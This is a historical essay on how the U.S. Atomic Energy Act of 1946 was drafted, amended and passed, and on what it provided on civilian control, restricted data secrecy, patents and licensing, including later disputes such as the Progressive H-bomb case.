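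Morrison was right about cars. Nuclear power plants did arrive, but more slowly than Szilard expected. Private companies could not own reactors until Congress changed the law in 1954 (Holl, Anders and Buck, 1985, *The United States' Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984*). The first full-scale American nuclear power station opened in 1957, and its electricity cost far more than electricity from coal. Utilities did not begin ordering reactors on grounds of cost until the 1960s. The law may have contributed to the delay, but the witnesses had also underestimated the difficulty of the engineering.

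The most useful lesson for the senators was that peaceful and military work needed the same material. Tydings reasoned that countries running ships and power stations on atomic energy would already have the plants for making bombs and would have only a short step left, and Groves agreed. Their reasoning was sound, and it meant that Congress could not regulate weapons without also regulating the power industry.

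### How far the lessons changed the senators' minds

Tydings's point strengthened the case for government ownership, but both sides had already accepted it before the hearings. The hearings probably had more effect on how McMahon and his staff drafted their own bill. Condon and Newman could draft clauses from the testimony more easily than a senator who had attended half the sessions. McMahon introduced the bill on 20 December, the last day of that month's hearings. According to The President and the Bomb, its first version represented the views of the project's scientists.

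The U.S. Congress opened the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) by declaring that the social, economic and political effects of civilian atomic energy "cannot now be determined". Legislators had good reason to write that after hearing conflicting forecasts about peaceful uses from Groves and Szilard.

The lessons did less to correct individual misunderstandings. Millikin, from the mining state of Colorado, repeatedly asked Morrison about protective clothing made of lead. Morrison explained that only a shield's weight mattered and that nobody could carry enough of any material for protection from the radiation after an explosion; a rescuer might need 50 tons. Millikin kept returning to the subject until Hart asked, to laughter, "Where is lead mined?" When Connally asked whether a bomb released more energy than its makers put in, Groves mentioned the equivalence of mass and energy, and Connally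 replied, "That explains the whole thing to me."

Experts sometimes misled the senators. Groves told them that radiation had caused relatively few casualties in Japan and that, according to doctors, it was "a very pleasant way to die". Morrison agreed that blast and heat had done most of the damage. But according to the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy, he also described people near the explosion who had escaped both and died two or three weeks later, bleeding through unbroken skin and unable to fight infection. Five of the eleven senators missed that session.

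Oppenheimer later briefed members of Congress on "denaturing", or treating atomic fuel to make it hard to use in a bomb. They found his explanation baffling and regretted that there was no simpler way to keep the peace. Their discomfort was reasonable, as a group of scientists including Oppenheimer afterwards advised against relying on denaturing to guarantee even a year's warning, according to Brotherhood of the Bomb.

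The testimony did little to change the senators' views on secrecy. TIME's *The Congress* reported that after five months they still agreed that the United States should keep "the secret", although scientists insisted that there was none. The senators were arguing about whether civilians or the military should guard it.

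## From McMahon's bill to the signed law, December 1945 to August 1946

McMahon introduced his bill, S. 1717, on 20 December 1945, and Truman signed it on 1 August 1946. Congress kept most of the structure McMahon had proposed for the commission, but it reversed his policy on scientific information.

### Who wrote the bill

The Senate Military Affairs Committee probably did not draft S. 1717, although some accounts say it did, because McMahon had persuaded the Senate to give the subject to a different committee. TIME credited McMahon himself, but the press usually credits a bill's sponsor, and he had a capable staff.

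Hewlett and Anderson, the AEC's official historians, name two lawyers as the drafters: James R. Newman, the special committee's assistant, and Byron Miller. Consistent with this, AIP's *Byron S. Miller papers, 1941-1946*, an archival catalogue, lists drafts of legislation among the documents Miller kept, and Atomic Insights, a pro-nuclear blog, calls him one of the people most responsible for writing the law. Miller also published a history of the law's passage, so some of what later writers know about the bill comes from one of its drafters.

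Both lawyers had worked at the Office of War Mobilization and Reconversion, whose head, John Snyder, had criticised the May–Johnson bill to Truman that autumn. S. 1717 therefore grew partly out of criticism within Truman's administration, as well as the scientists' campaign.

### What the first version contained

Newman and Miller replaced the May–Johnson bill's nine part-time commissioners with five full-time ones, whom the President could dismiss at will. This addressed the complaint that the May–Johnson commission would have been accountable to nobody. Federal law already barred active-duty officers from most civil posts. The May–Johnson bill had waived that rule for the atomic agency, and Newman and Miller kept serving officers off the commission by leaving the waiver out of S. 1717.

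The bill's policy on information was its most liberal part. *United States Atomic Energy Commission formed*, a short history from the Y-12 uranium plant at Oak Ridge, quotes the December text, which listed among the bill's purposes "free dissemination of basic scientific information" and "maximum liberality in dissemination of related technical information". A later section repeated that anyone could freely share basic scientific information in the fields the commission covered. The commission could restrict technical information, but the drafters evidently wanted it to do so sparingly.

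Hearings on the bill began in January 1946. Truman wrote to McMahon on 1 February, in a letter the Truman Library reproduces, that he considered the subject "of paramount importance and urgency". He asked for an all-civilian commission and real freedom to do independent research. He also wanted the law to require owners of patents on atomic devices to license them to others for a fee. With this letter Truman publicly sided with McMahon, which he had never quite done with May and Johnson.

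Groves opposed the bill. According to Atomic Archive, he thought its security provisions were weak and the military's role was too small. He also objected to civilians having custody of the bombs. His complaint about security soon gained the most support because of events in Canada.

### The Canadian spy case

Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, had defected in September 1945 with documents showing that the Soviet Union was running spies in Canada. The Canadian and American governments kept this quiet for five months. A Washington columnist then reported that the Russians were after atomic secrets, and on 16 February 1946 the defection became front-page news. Canadian authorities arrested 22 people.

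Brotherhood of the Bomb suggests that Groves may have been the columnist's source. He had a motive, since he was trying to persuade the same senators that McMahon's bill was too lax, but the evidence supports only a suspicion.

McMahon called a closed session and summoned Groves, Secretary of State Byrnes and J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). Groves told the senators that Alan Nunn May, a British physicist, had passed information about the Manhattan Project to Soviet agents. Nunn May had worked in Montreal on the British and Canadian side of the project and had visited the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago.

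The Nunn May case was a better argument for stronger penalties and for checking people with access to secret work than for restricting the publication of basic science. Nunn May was a trusted scientist who broke secrecy rules that were already strict, and tighter rules on what physicists could publish in journals would not have stopped him. The senators did not separate these questions. According to the FAS history of classification, Congress already worried that the Espionage Act of 1917 gave too little protection to atomic information, and the news from Canada reinforced that worry.

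The scientists also felt the change in mood. Willy Higinbotham ran the Washington office of the scientists' federation. According to Brotherhood of the Bomb, he met FBI agents secretly each week in a coffee shop on 14th Street and briefed them on the National Committee on Atomic Information. The FBI suspected this allied group of Communist ties, and its sponsoring organisation shared offices with the federation. Higinbotham and some colleagues hoped to avoid suspicion themselves by cooperating quietly.

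### From "dissemination" to "control"

Conservative members of the committee then rewrote the section on information and changed its title from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information". The December draft had divided atomic knowledge into basic science, which was free, and related technical information, which the commission could restrict. The new section created a single category, "restricted data", that covered nearly the whole field and remained secret until the commission decided to release it. Scientists who could previously have assumed they were free to publish basic physics now had to ask whether a new result fell within a definition that included "the production of fissionable material" and its use to produce power.

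The spy case was only one reason for this. According to FAS, people also found it hard to draw a line between basic and technical information. In 1940, for example, American scientists measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons and chose not to publish the result. It looked like ordinary physics, but it showed that graphite, a form of carbon, would work well as the material that slows neutrons in a pile. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Under the December draft, a physicist could reasonably have called the carbon measurement basic science and published it.

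McMahon's committee would have faced this problem even if Gouzenko had not defected. Its members had also agreed for months that the country should keep "the secret". The news of his defection probably mattered most because of its timing. It broke when the committee was about to settle the wording, and it made the liberal draft hard for any senator to defend.

FAS also suggests that wartime secrecy had made peacetime controls seem less strange to scientists than they would have before 1940. This is hard to reconcile with the anger many of them had shown over the May–Johnson bill's penalties. Still, they fought the new information section less than they fought an amendment on the armed services that the committee was considering in the same weeks.

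### The Vandenberg amendment

Vandenberg wanted to give the armed services a formal role without putting officers on the commission. In March 1946 he proposed a military liaison board, and most of the committee supported him over McMahon's opposition. According to Hewlett and Anderson, the first version required the commission to consult the board on every atomic matter that the board judged to concern "the common defense and security". It also allowed the board to examine whatever came before the commission and to appeal the commission's decisions to the President.

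The wording was very broad. Power stations and bombs needed the same material, as senators had learned at the hearings, so the board could have found a defence interest in a power reactor, a shipment of uranium to a university or a paper on neutrons. The board could not have overruled the commissioners, and the President could have rejected its appeals. But commissioners who expected an appeal over any decision might have started clearing everything with the armed services first.

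TIME reported that after five months of argument the senators thought they had nearly settled on a bill, but were "sadly mistaken". Opponents of the amendment had quickly revived the previous autumn's campaign. The scientists' federation and the Emergency Conference for the Civilian Control of Atomic Energy urged people to write to the committee, and many did. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, warned that the amendment could lead to military fascism. This was an extreme claim to make about an advisory board, but it came from a Cabinet member and newspapers printed it. According to the National WWII Museum, the public generally sided with the scientists. Voters could also understand a dispute over who should supervise whom much more easily than the difference between basic and technical information.

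Vandenberg partly gave way, and early in April the committee agreed on new wording. The board became the Military Liaison Committee, and the commission had to consult it on "military applications" of atomic energy instead of everything related to defence. The officers on the liaison committee could still decide which matters counted as military applications, and the services could still take a disagreement to the President. McMahon and the scientists' organisations accepted this, and the organisations returned to supporting the bill.

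The committee made other changes that spring with much less publicity. It gave the commissioners staggered five-year terms and allowed the President to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. This protected them from a President who merely disliked their policies, and restored some of the independence that critics had attacked in the May–Johnson bill. The amended bill also created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, a permanent committee with members from both houses, to oversee the commission. Vandenberg had proposed a similar joint committee in September 1945.

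McMahon reported the amended bill to the Senate on 19 April with the report *Atomic power. Atomic energy act of 1946* (1946). The Senate passed it on 1 June by voice vote, without dissent. A voice vote doesn't record individual senators' opinions, but most potential opponents had already expressed their views. Johnson, for example, who sponsored the rival bill, sat on the committee that rewrote this one.

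### The House amendments

In the House, the bill went to the Military Affairs Committee, chaired by Andrew May, whose own bill it was meant to replace. It didn't reach the floor until mid-July. Adolph Sabath of Illinois, chairman of the Rules Committee, which decides what the House will debate, cleared the bill on 13 July with a report titled *Atomic power. Consideration of S. 1717* (1946).

Many House members wanted more military influence, more secrecy and more room for private patents. They succeeded at once on military influence when the House voted, according to TIME, to put a military representative on the commission. This change would have undone the central promise of McMahon's bill.

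House members attacked a clause that anticipated sharing information on industrial uses with other countries. Representative Charles Elston, an Ohio Republican, argued that this amounted to promising industrial secrets to other nations in advance. The House struck out the clause by 99 votes to 94, according to *Industrial Uses* (1946), a report in New Zealand's Evening Star. Fewer than half of the House's 435 members voted. Helen Gahagan Douglas, who had sponsored McMahon's bill in the House, defended the section on information against the charge that it would give away the bomb. She argued that the American lead in weapons could only be temporary, but that a law encouraging research could preserve the country's lead in science.

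The Senate's bill barred private patents on weapons and on the production of fissionable material, and required owners of other atomic patents to license them. Atomic Insights lists the American Bar Association, the National Association of Manufacturers and the House's own patents committee among the objectors. Some critics called the patent section "socialistic", and others saw it as a threat to the whole patent system. The House replaced it with terms more favourable to inventors. Supporters of private enterprise who cared little about the military's role thus had a separate reason to vote to change the bill.

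The House passed its amended version on 20 July by 265 votes to 79. Members could vote for it believing that the commission would include a military officer and that industry would have ordinary patents, so the large majority was not a majority for McMahon's bill.

### The conference and the signature

A conference committee of senators and representatives then met to agree on a single text. May submitted the conference report on 25 July, five days after the House vote, and the House accepted it on 26 July, according to AIP. By then most of the substantive House amendments had been removed.

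TIME credited the senators' firmness, "led by Arthur Vandenberg", for the return of an all-civilian commission. Many scientists had treated Vandenberg as the chief threat to civilian control in March, but by July he was its most useful defender, because nobody in the House could accuse him of indifference to the military. The senators could also answer the demand for an officer on the commission by pointing to his liaison committee, which already gave the services a way to be heard. The House seems to have won one point on officers, a requirement that the director of the commission's division of military application be a member of the armed forces.

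Millikin did the most to save the Senate's section on patents, and spoke for 90 minutes in the conference. Miller (1948), in *A Law Is Passed*, praised his careful study of the House's objections. According to Miller, in a passage that Atomic Insights quotes, Millikin concluded that only the Senate's section could both protect secrecy and serve the public in a field "developed entirely at taxpayers' expense".

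Atomic Insights offers a less flattering explanation. Millikin had been president of an oil company, Kinney-Coastal Oil, and held a share in oil shale claims, so cheap atomic power might have cost him money. The blog calls this a "smoking gun", but it shows only that he had a financial interest, not that he acted on it. The blog itself says there is no evidence that even the section's opponents accused him of acting for the oil industry, although they had good reason to look for such an argument. Most estimates in the summer of 1946 also put atomic power years away. Many senators shared Millikin's stated reason, since the government had paid two billion dollars for the technology, and the Senate had passed the section without dissent before he spoke.

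The senators also restored the clause on sharing industrial information. Under the final text of the Act, reproduced in The President and the Bomb, the United States would share such information with other countries on a reciprocal basis once there were "effective and enforceable safeguards" against destructive use. Elston had less to fear from this than he claimed, because the Act also forbade any exchange of information on industrial uses until Congress declared that the safeguards existed.

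Truman signed the bill on 1 August 1946.

### The three texts compared

| | May–Johnson bill, October 1945 | McMahon's first version, December 1945 | Final Act, August 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioners | Nine, part-time, hard for the President to dismiss | Five, full-time, dismissible at will | Five, full-time, with five-year terms, dismissible only for cause |
| Officers | Could hold the top posts | None on the commission | None on the commission; one directs military application, and the services can appeal to the President |
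| Secrecy | The commission writes the rules; up to ten years in prison by most accounts | Basic science free; technical information released as liberally as possible | Nearly all atomic data secret until the commission releases them; death penalty possible for betraying secrets to harm the country |
| Patents | The commission holds atomic patents | Owners must license private inventions | No private patents on weapons or on making fissionable material; compulsory licences for other important uses |
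| Private research | Subject to broad control by the commission | Free in basic science, with government support | Government support, but under the commission's control of data and material |

The Act's provisions on commissioners and officers stayed close to McMahon's first version. An officer could no longer run the whole enterprise as Groves had. However, the President lost the power to dismiss commissioners at will, which weakened one of the remedies the petitioners from Chicago and Oak Ridge had wanted.

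The Act was in some ways stricter on secrecy than the May–Johnson bill, which the scientists had defeated. That bill would have let the commission write its own security rules, and those could have been mild. Under the Act, Congress made almost the whole subject secret, and information could be removed from secrecy only if the commission decided to do so. The aims of McMahon's December draft had included "free dissemination" of basic science, while those of the Act included "control of scientific and technical information" that would allow enough dissemination to encourage progress.

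The Act's effect on private research is harder to judge. The Nuclear Museum describes the May–Johnson bill as giving the government complete control over atomic development, with limited nonprofit research. The Act directed the commission to assist and foster private research, and universities could apply to it for money and material. But the commission owned all the fissionable material and decided which results in the restricted field scientists could publish. Edward Levi had objected to the earlier bill because it would let the government judge how research should be done. A physicist who wanted to work with plutonium in 1947 would still need the government to approve his research, although civilians would now make the decision.

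## What the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 provided

Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission the job of owning and running the atomic industry, as well as licensing and inspecting anyone else who wanted to work in the field. Governments often keep these two jobs separate. The Act's 21 sections set out the Commission's powers and gave the President, the armed services, Congress and the courts ways to check them.

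### The commission and its overseers

The President chose the five commissioners with the Senate's consent and named one of them chairman. Commissioners could hold no other job and earned $15,000 a year, or $17,500 for the chairman. The first commissioners' terms would all end on 1 August 1948, two years after Truman signed the Act, and from then on one term would end each year. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and Amendments* (Udell, 1976) lists a July 1948 law that extended the sitting members' terms.

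A General Manager handled daily operations. Unlike the powerful Administrator in the May–Johnson bill, he had only the functions that the commissioners gave him. The President appointed him, again with the Senate's consent, and the commissioners could only recommend whom to appoint or dismiss.

The commissioners appointed the heads of the AEC's four divisions: Research, Production, Engineering and Military Application. The director of Military Application had to be a member of the armed forces, and Congress waived the ban on officers in civil posts for this one job.

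Two outside committees advised the commissioners. The General Advisory Committee, nine civilians whom the President appointed for six-year terms, gave scientific and technical advice and had to meet at least four times a year. The Military Liaison Committee represented the War and Navy Departments, whose secretaries decided how many members it had. The AEC had to keep this committee informed about military applications, and the committee had to tell the AEC about the two departments' work on atomic energy.

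If the liaison committee thought an action or failure to act by the AEC had harmed the services' interests, it could complain to the Secretaries of War and the Navy. Either secretary could then take the matter to the President, whose decision was final. Both secretaries were civilians, so the officers on the committee needed a civilian's support before the President had to hear their case.

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had nine senators and nine representatives, with no more than five from one party in either group. Every bill mainly about atomic energy went to it. It could summon witnesses, demand documents and hire its own experts, and the AEC had to keep it "fully and currently informed". This oversight partly answered the scientists who had complained in 1945 that a secretive commission could hide its own mistakes. But the other 513 members of Congress would have to rely heavily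 on what these eighteen told them. The AEC also had to report to Congress every January and July, and people could challenge its decisions in court under the new Administrative Procedure Act.

### Who could own materials and plants

The U.S. Congress divided atomic materials into three classes and controlled them more strictly the more directly they could be used in a bomb. "Source material" meant mainly uranium and thorium ores. Private companies could mine and own these, but needed a licence to sell or move them once mined. Only the AEC could own "fissionable material", such as plutonium and enriched uranium. It could lend this material to a laboratory or hospital, but never enough for a weapon. "Byproduct material" meant the other radioactive substances that reactors produced, many of them useful in medicine and research. The AEC could give or sell these to people who could handle them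 safely.

Section 4 made the AEC the only owner of plants for producing fissionable material, except for research equipment that could not make enough for a bomb "within a reasonable period of time". Conant had wanted this kind of threshold for universities, but Congress based it on the material needed for a bomb and left the AEC to judge which equipment qualified. A university could therefore own a small reactor, but it could not tell from the Act how small the reactor had to be.

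The government owned the plants, but the AEC could hire companies to operate them, as the Army had done during the war, provided that the companies accepted frequent inspections and did not subcontract without permission. The President decided at least once a year how much fissionable material the plants should make.

### Custody of weapons and the authority to use them

Under section 6, the AEC could make atomic bombs only with the President's express consent, which it had to obtain at least once a year. Nobody else could make or acquire an atomic weapon without authorisation. The Act's definition of a "person" included government agencies, so this ban applied to the Army as well as private companies. However, the President could order the AEC to deliver weapons to the armed forces, or could authorise the forces to make their own.

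The President and the Bomb explains that this section concerns custody, meaning who physically holds the weapons, and does not settle who may order their use. People often cite it as the legal basis for the President's authority to order a nuclear attack, probably because one clause lets the President have weapons delivered "for such use as he deems necessary in the interest of national defense". That clause gives the purpose of a delivery, but it does not set out who may order an attack, whom that person must consult or how the order should reach a bomber crew. The Act also lists the "use" of bombs among the subjects on which the AEC had to consult the Military Liaison Committee, but it does not say who decides.

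Under Truman, the AEC held almost the entire stockpile because officials feared that the military might use the weapons too soon. From Eisenhower's presidency onwards, the armed services held nearly every weapon but still could not use one without the President's authority, given directly or delegated. The section let the President decide who held the weapons, so he could end civilian custody without Congress amending it.

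### Licences and treaties

Congress expected peaceful uses to arrive eventually and wanted to review each one before it began. When the AEC thought a civilian use had become practical, section 7 required it to send the President a report estimating the social, political, economic and international effects. The President would pass the report to Congress with his recommendations. The AEC then had to wait until Congress had been in session for ninety days. If Congress did nothing in that time, the AEC could start issuing licences.

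The licences came with rules meant to prevent monopoly. No licence could be exclusive, and the AEC could revoke any of them. If a company might use a licence to keep competitors out, the AEC had to refuse the licence or attach conditions to it. Licensees also had to share technical information with the AEC when it wanted to help others enter the business.

Section 8 dealt with the State Department's earlier objection about international negotiations. Any later treaty approved by the Senate, or later agreement approved by Congress, would override any conflicting parts of the Act. Negotiators could therefore offer other countries more than the Act allowed, subject to that approval. The section did not cover the wartime agreements with Britain and Canada, because they predated the Act and Congress had never approved them.

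### Why restricted data was "born secret"

Section 10 defined restricted data as "all data" about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power. Senators added this definition in April 1946, according to *Liminal 1946* (2013), a post on the nuclear-secrecy blog Restricted Data.

*Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a chapter from a history of government secrecy, describes restricted data as a unique category. Anything that fitted the definition was secret from the moment somebody wrote it down or worked it out, whereas other government information becomes secret only when an official decides that it should. The AEC could decide only whether to release it. Officials and lawyers later called such information "born secret" or "born classified", although neither phrase is in the Act.

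Information could also be restricted data even if it did not come from the government. A physicist who had never worked on the bomb could produce restricted data through his own calculations at home. If he had no security clearance, he might not have the right to keep his own notes.

The case for such a strict rule was that a new discovery might be too dangerous to leave unprotected while officials considered it. The rule also affected few people outside the government at first, because nearly all American atomic research had taken place in secret government projects.

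Disclosing information that met the Act's definition of restricted data was not always a crime. To convict someone, prosecutors also had to prove what the person intended or had reason to believe, and only the Attorney General could order a prosecution.

| Offence | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| Disclosing restricted data with intent to injure the United States | Death or life in prison if the jury recommended it; otherwise 20 years and $20,000 |
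| Disclosing restricted data with intent to give a foreign nation an advantage | 20 years and $20,000 |
| Disclosing restricted data with reason to believe that it will be used to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage | 10 years and $10,000 |
| Owning a production plant, or holding fissionable material or an atomic weapon, without authority | 5 years and $10,000, but up to death with intent to injure the United States |
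| Most other violations | 2 years and $5,000, but 20 years and $20,000 with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation |

These conditions gave only slight protection to a scientist who made an innocent mistake. Foreign scientists read American journals, so a prosecutor could argue that the author of any useful article on reactors had reason to expect another country to benefit.

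### The first disputes over private work

One dispute about privately written information began before the Act passed. *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes how nine young scientists at the University of Pennsylvania, none of whom had worked on the Manhattan Project, tried in late 1945 to work out how the bomb functioned. They used the Smyth Report and prewar articles, and turned their seminars into a book. One chapter described implosion, in which explosives squeeze the bomb's core until it can sustain a runaway chain reaction. The Nagasaki bomb had used this method, which was still secret.

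The War Department's reviewers did not know what to do with the manuscript. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, pointed out that they could not ask the authors to remove particular details without revealing which guesses were right. He wanted the department to make no comment. Groves insisted that the section on bomb design be cut, and the scientists agreed in the summer of 1946.

The Act then made matters worse for them, because the AEC, which took over the case in January 1947, had to recover every early copy if the deleted section was restricted data. The authors had sent out 30 or 40 copies, and the publisher had apparently lost the list of recipients. The book appeared in late 1948 without the section, and hardly anyone noticed it.

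Others complied when the government objected. In March 1950, the AEC asked *Scientific American* to remove parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine cut several sentences and destroyed 3,000 printed copies. In the 1960s, four companies stopped private research on enriching uranium with centrifuges at the AEC's request. Because everyone complied, no court had to decide whether Congress could make a private citizen's own ideas secret.

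### The *Progressive* case

In February 1979, freelance writer Howard Morland finished an article for *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, on how a hydrogen bomb works. In such a bomb, a fission explosion sets off fusion, the joining of light nuclei, which can release far more energy. Morland wanted to show that official secrecy did not protect the country and kept the public out of the debate about nuclear weapons.

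The magazine asked the Department of Energy, which had inherited the AEC's authority over secrecy, to check the article's technical details. Officials replied that parts of the article were restricted data and offered to help rewrite them. The editors refused, and the government sued. On 9 March, federal judge Robert Warren temporarily blocked publication.

In *'Born Classified'*, the lawyer James Goodale (1979) explained why the government's argument was unusual. On that argument, the government needed to show only that the article fitted the definition of restricted data and that the magazine had the knowledge the law required. It did not have to show that anyone had classified or leaked the information.

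The editors answered that Morland had used public sources and that other countries could do the same. Bethe, whose own article had several sentences removed in 1950, gave evidence for the government. He did not believe that scientists outside the weapons programme knew the design Morland described.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Warren (1979) granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March against publication of the article. He doubted that it was a "do-it yourself" guide, since a country also needed a large industry and skilled scientists to build a hydrogen bomb, but he found that it could help a medium-sized nation build one sooner. He reasoned that a later court could correct him if he wrongly silenced the magazine, whereas wrongly allowing publication might "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

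Warren's decision gave only limited support to the idea of born-secret information. He applied the 1954 law that had replaced the 1946 Act and contained a very similar definition, and he treated that law as an important difference from earlier press cases. But he also found that publication would cause direct and irreparable harm, and wrote that this would have justified an injunction even without the law. He did not rule that the government could suppress harmless information merely because it fitted the definition. His finding of harm was also open to dispute, because the expert witnesses disagreed about it.

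The magazine appealed. According to Wellerstein, the appeal judges were sceptical that work based on readily available information could be a secret. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* recounts that the government dropped the case after other publications revealed how the bomb worked, so no higher court settled the question. By then, according to *The H-Bomb Case*, the editors had been under court order for six months and nineteen days.

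The government still claims authority over privately produced information. Since 1998, such information has counted as restricted data only if the Secretary of Energy or the deputy secretary personally decides so in writing. The Secretary first did so in June 2001, for information about a laser method of separating isotopes.

### What inventors could patent

Restricted data would have been hard to protect under ordinary patent law, because a patent applicant must describe the invention fully enough for another skilled person to copy it, and the government then publishes the description. In *Patents and Atomic Energy*, Newman and Miller defended the solution in section 11, which had grown out of the bill they drafted. They considered permanently secret patents absurd because nobody could sensibly fight a lawsuit over one.

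Captain Robert Lavender, a patent adviser to the OSRD, told McMahon's committee that the government had filed patent applications covering the atomic bomb during the war because he worried that an outside inventor might file first. The applications were kept in separate safes at the Patent Office, but this did not entirely reassure the senators.

Section 11 barred new patents on inventions useful only for making fissionable material or atomic weapons, cancelled existing ones, and promised their owners compensation. If an invention had other uses, the owner lost only the atomic rights. Newman and Miller gave the example of a high-vacuum pump that could be used both in ordinary factories and in separating isotopes. Its inventor could still stop a competitor from copying it for ordinary factories, but not for licensed atomic production.

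The Act was even more generous to research. If a cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator, was patented after the Act, a university could build its own copy without paying the inventor, but another company could not make copies to sell to universities. Inventors could keep patents on civilian uses such as power, but could be required to license them to others.

Newman and Miller argued that an inventor of weapons or production equipment lost little of practical value, since the government was the only lawful customer. Their argument was reasonable about sales, but the AEC was also the main user of these inventions, and its employees sat on the board that considered compensation. An inventor who thought the payment too low could go to court, which took time and money.

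### A power reactor and a British partner in 1947

Suppose an American company in 1947 wanted to build a reactor, sell the electricity and share the design with a partner in Britain. Its engineers could have started work, because the Act did not require a licence for research and development. They could also have tested an experimental model, within the rules on materials and production plants. But their drawings would have been restricted data from the first day, because they concerned the use of fissionable material to produce power. If the company took an AEC contract to get access to government data, the FBI would also have had to investigate its staff before they saw any.

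Section 4 would have stopped the company from building a full-sized reactor for itself. A reactor running on natural uranium also makes plutonium, and the Act counted any equipment capable of making fissionable material as a production plant, even if the owner wanted only electricity. The company could have owned such a plant only if it was for research and too small to make a bomb's worth of plutonium in a reasonable time, which ruled out a reactor for a commercial power station. The company could have built the reactor for the AEC with a licence under section 4(e) and run it under contract, but the AEC would have owned both the reactor and the plutonium.

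The company might have tried to avoid section 4 with a reactor that ran on almost pure uranium-235 and made no plutonium. But that fuel was also fissionable material, so the company would have had to borrow it from the AEC under section 5. The company would then have needed a licence under section 7, which the AEC could not have issued until it had reported to Congress and waited ninety days. In 1947 nobody had a power reactor practical enough for the AEC to make that report.

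Section 7 also barred the AEC from licensing a civilian use that made fissionable material as a side effect, apart from the research and production that sections 3 and 4 allowed. An ordinary reactor makes such material, so a company could not have used one to get around the government's monopoly of production plants, even after the report and the ninety-day wait. If the AEC's own reactors generated useful power, it could sell that power to electricity companies.

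Section 10 would also have barred the plan to share the design, because Congress had not yet declared that effective international safeguards existed. An executive who sent the drawings to Britain anyway, to help its atomic programme, would have risked twenty years in prison. He could have faced the death penalty only if he had meant to injure the United States. The AEC could have removed the design from the restricted category only if it judged the design safe to publish, and the Soviet Union could then have obtained it too.

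Section 5 would have blocked more direct help. It barred the company from exporting fissionable material and from taking part "directly or indirectly" in producing any abroad. Sending engineers to help the British partner run a plutonium-making reactor would probably have broken the second rule, even if they had taken no American documents.

Congress loosened the rules for sharing information with other governments before it opened the field to private companies. In October 1951, it passed *Public Law 235* (U.S. Congress, 1951), which allowed the United States to share some restricted data with other nations, including information on reactor development. The President first needed a written recommendation from the National Security Council and had to determine that the exchange would not endanger American security. In January 1954, *Federal Control of Health and Safety Standards in Peacetime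 Private Atomic Energy* (Estep, 1954) still described the field as "a virtual government monopoly", and private companies could not own reactors until Congress replaced the Act that August.

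## Why Congress could legislate within a year

Congress created this government monopoly at a time when many Americans disliked public ownership. In an October 1945 Gallup poll, compiled in *The Quarter's Polls* (Jackson, 1946), people rejected public ownership of railroads by 56 per cent to 26, of banks by 55 to 34 and of coal mines by 49 to 38. They divided almost evenly on electric power companies. Yet both atomic bills put the making of a possible new fuel for power stations in government hands, and hardly anyone in Congress objected.

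### An industry without private owners

The government could own atomic energy without taking over anyone's business. In *Report to the Congress by the United States Atomic Energy Commission* (1947), the AEC's first commissioners, Lilienthal, Bacher and colleagues, listed the eight main installations they had taken over. They described only the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley as not government-owned, and even there the government owned some of the buildings and equipment. Congress therefore only had to decide which part of the government should hold the property, whereas nationalising the coal mines would have meant valuing and buying thousands of properties and defeating their owners' lobby.

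The contractors also had little to lose from a new agency, since they could expect to go on running the plants under it. They employed more than 50,000 people at the plants, while about 5,000 worked directly for the Army's project. According to a Department of Energy history of the project, Du Pont was determined to withdraw from Hanford, and General Electric agreed to replace it. In return, General Electric got a government-owned laboratory near its headquarters in Schenectady, New York, where it could work on atomic power.

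The War Department was not trying to keep the plants either. When Truman named the commissioners in October 1946, Patterson urged them to take over as early as possible and to release the Army's officers soon afterwards.

The fight over patents supports this explanation. Business groups lobbied on the patent provisions, the one part of the bill where companies and inventors had private rights to lose. If private companies had owned reactors in 1945, the same groups would probably have fought the rest of the bill as hard.

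### The Army as caretaker

Government ownership explains why business resisted so little, but not why Congress hurried, since Congress could have left the plants with the Army for years. Truman gave a reason to act sooner in his message of October 1945, in the Truman Library. The government had built the plants under powers Congress had granted to wage war, but the war was over and nobody had decided what the plants should be used for next.

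Groves at first expected to hand over to a civilian commission within months. Under a policy that the Department of Energy's history calls "hold the line", he closed the least useful plants, finished what was under construction and tried to keep the staff. By early 1946 he realised he might be in charge for a long time, so he extended most of the operating contracts to the middle of 1947 and began setting up national laboratories, although these decisions might limit the future commission's choices.

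The clearest evidence of harm from the delay comes from Los Alamos. In *Manhattan District History*, written at the laboratory in 1946 and 1947, Truslow and Smith (1961) said that the end of the war and "the absence of national legislation" had left its managers to work out their own policy. Some people wanted to turn the laboratory into a monument, some wanted it to do only peaceful research, and others thought it had to go on making bombs. Some of the staff "preferred not to gamble on the outcome" and left. According to *Los Alamos*, a history of the laboratory, Norris Bradbury, who became director in October 1945, bet that the government would eventually agree with him that the country needed the laboratory, and he began rebuilding it for peacetime before there was a law.

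The Army concluded that the departures had left Los Alamos unable, at least for a time, to keep Nagasaki-type implosion bombs ready for use. It turned to making the Hiroshima type, which needed fewer specialists but wasted uranium-235.

It is unclear how many of these departures a law could have prevented. Truslow and Smith also mention professors who were due back at their universities, about 1,600 enlisted men whom the Army was discharging, and a water shortage in the winter of 1945–46 that turned many people against living there. The managers had encouraged some people to leave by announcing that they would stop paying for the journey home, so that staff had to decide whether to go or commit to staying. Others disliked the work. Samuel Allison, a Chicago physicist, told TIME that the Army wanted to pay scientists "to produce things, and keep quiet".

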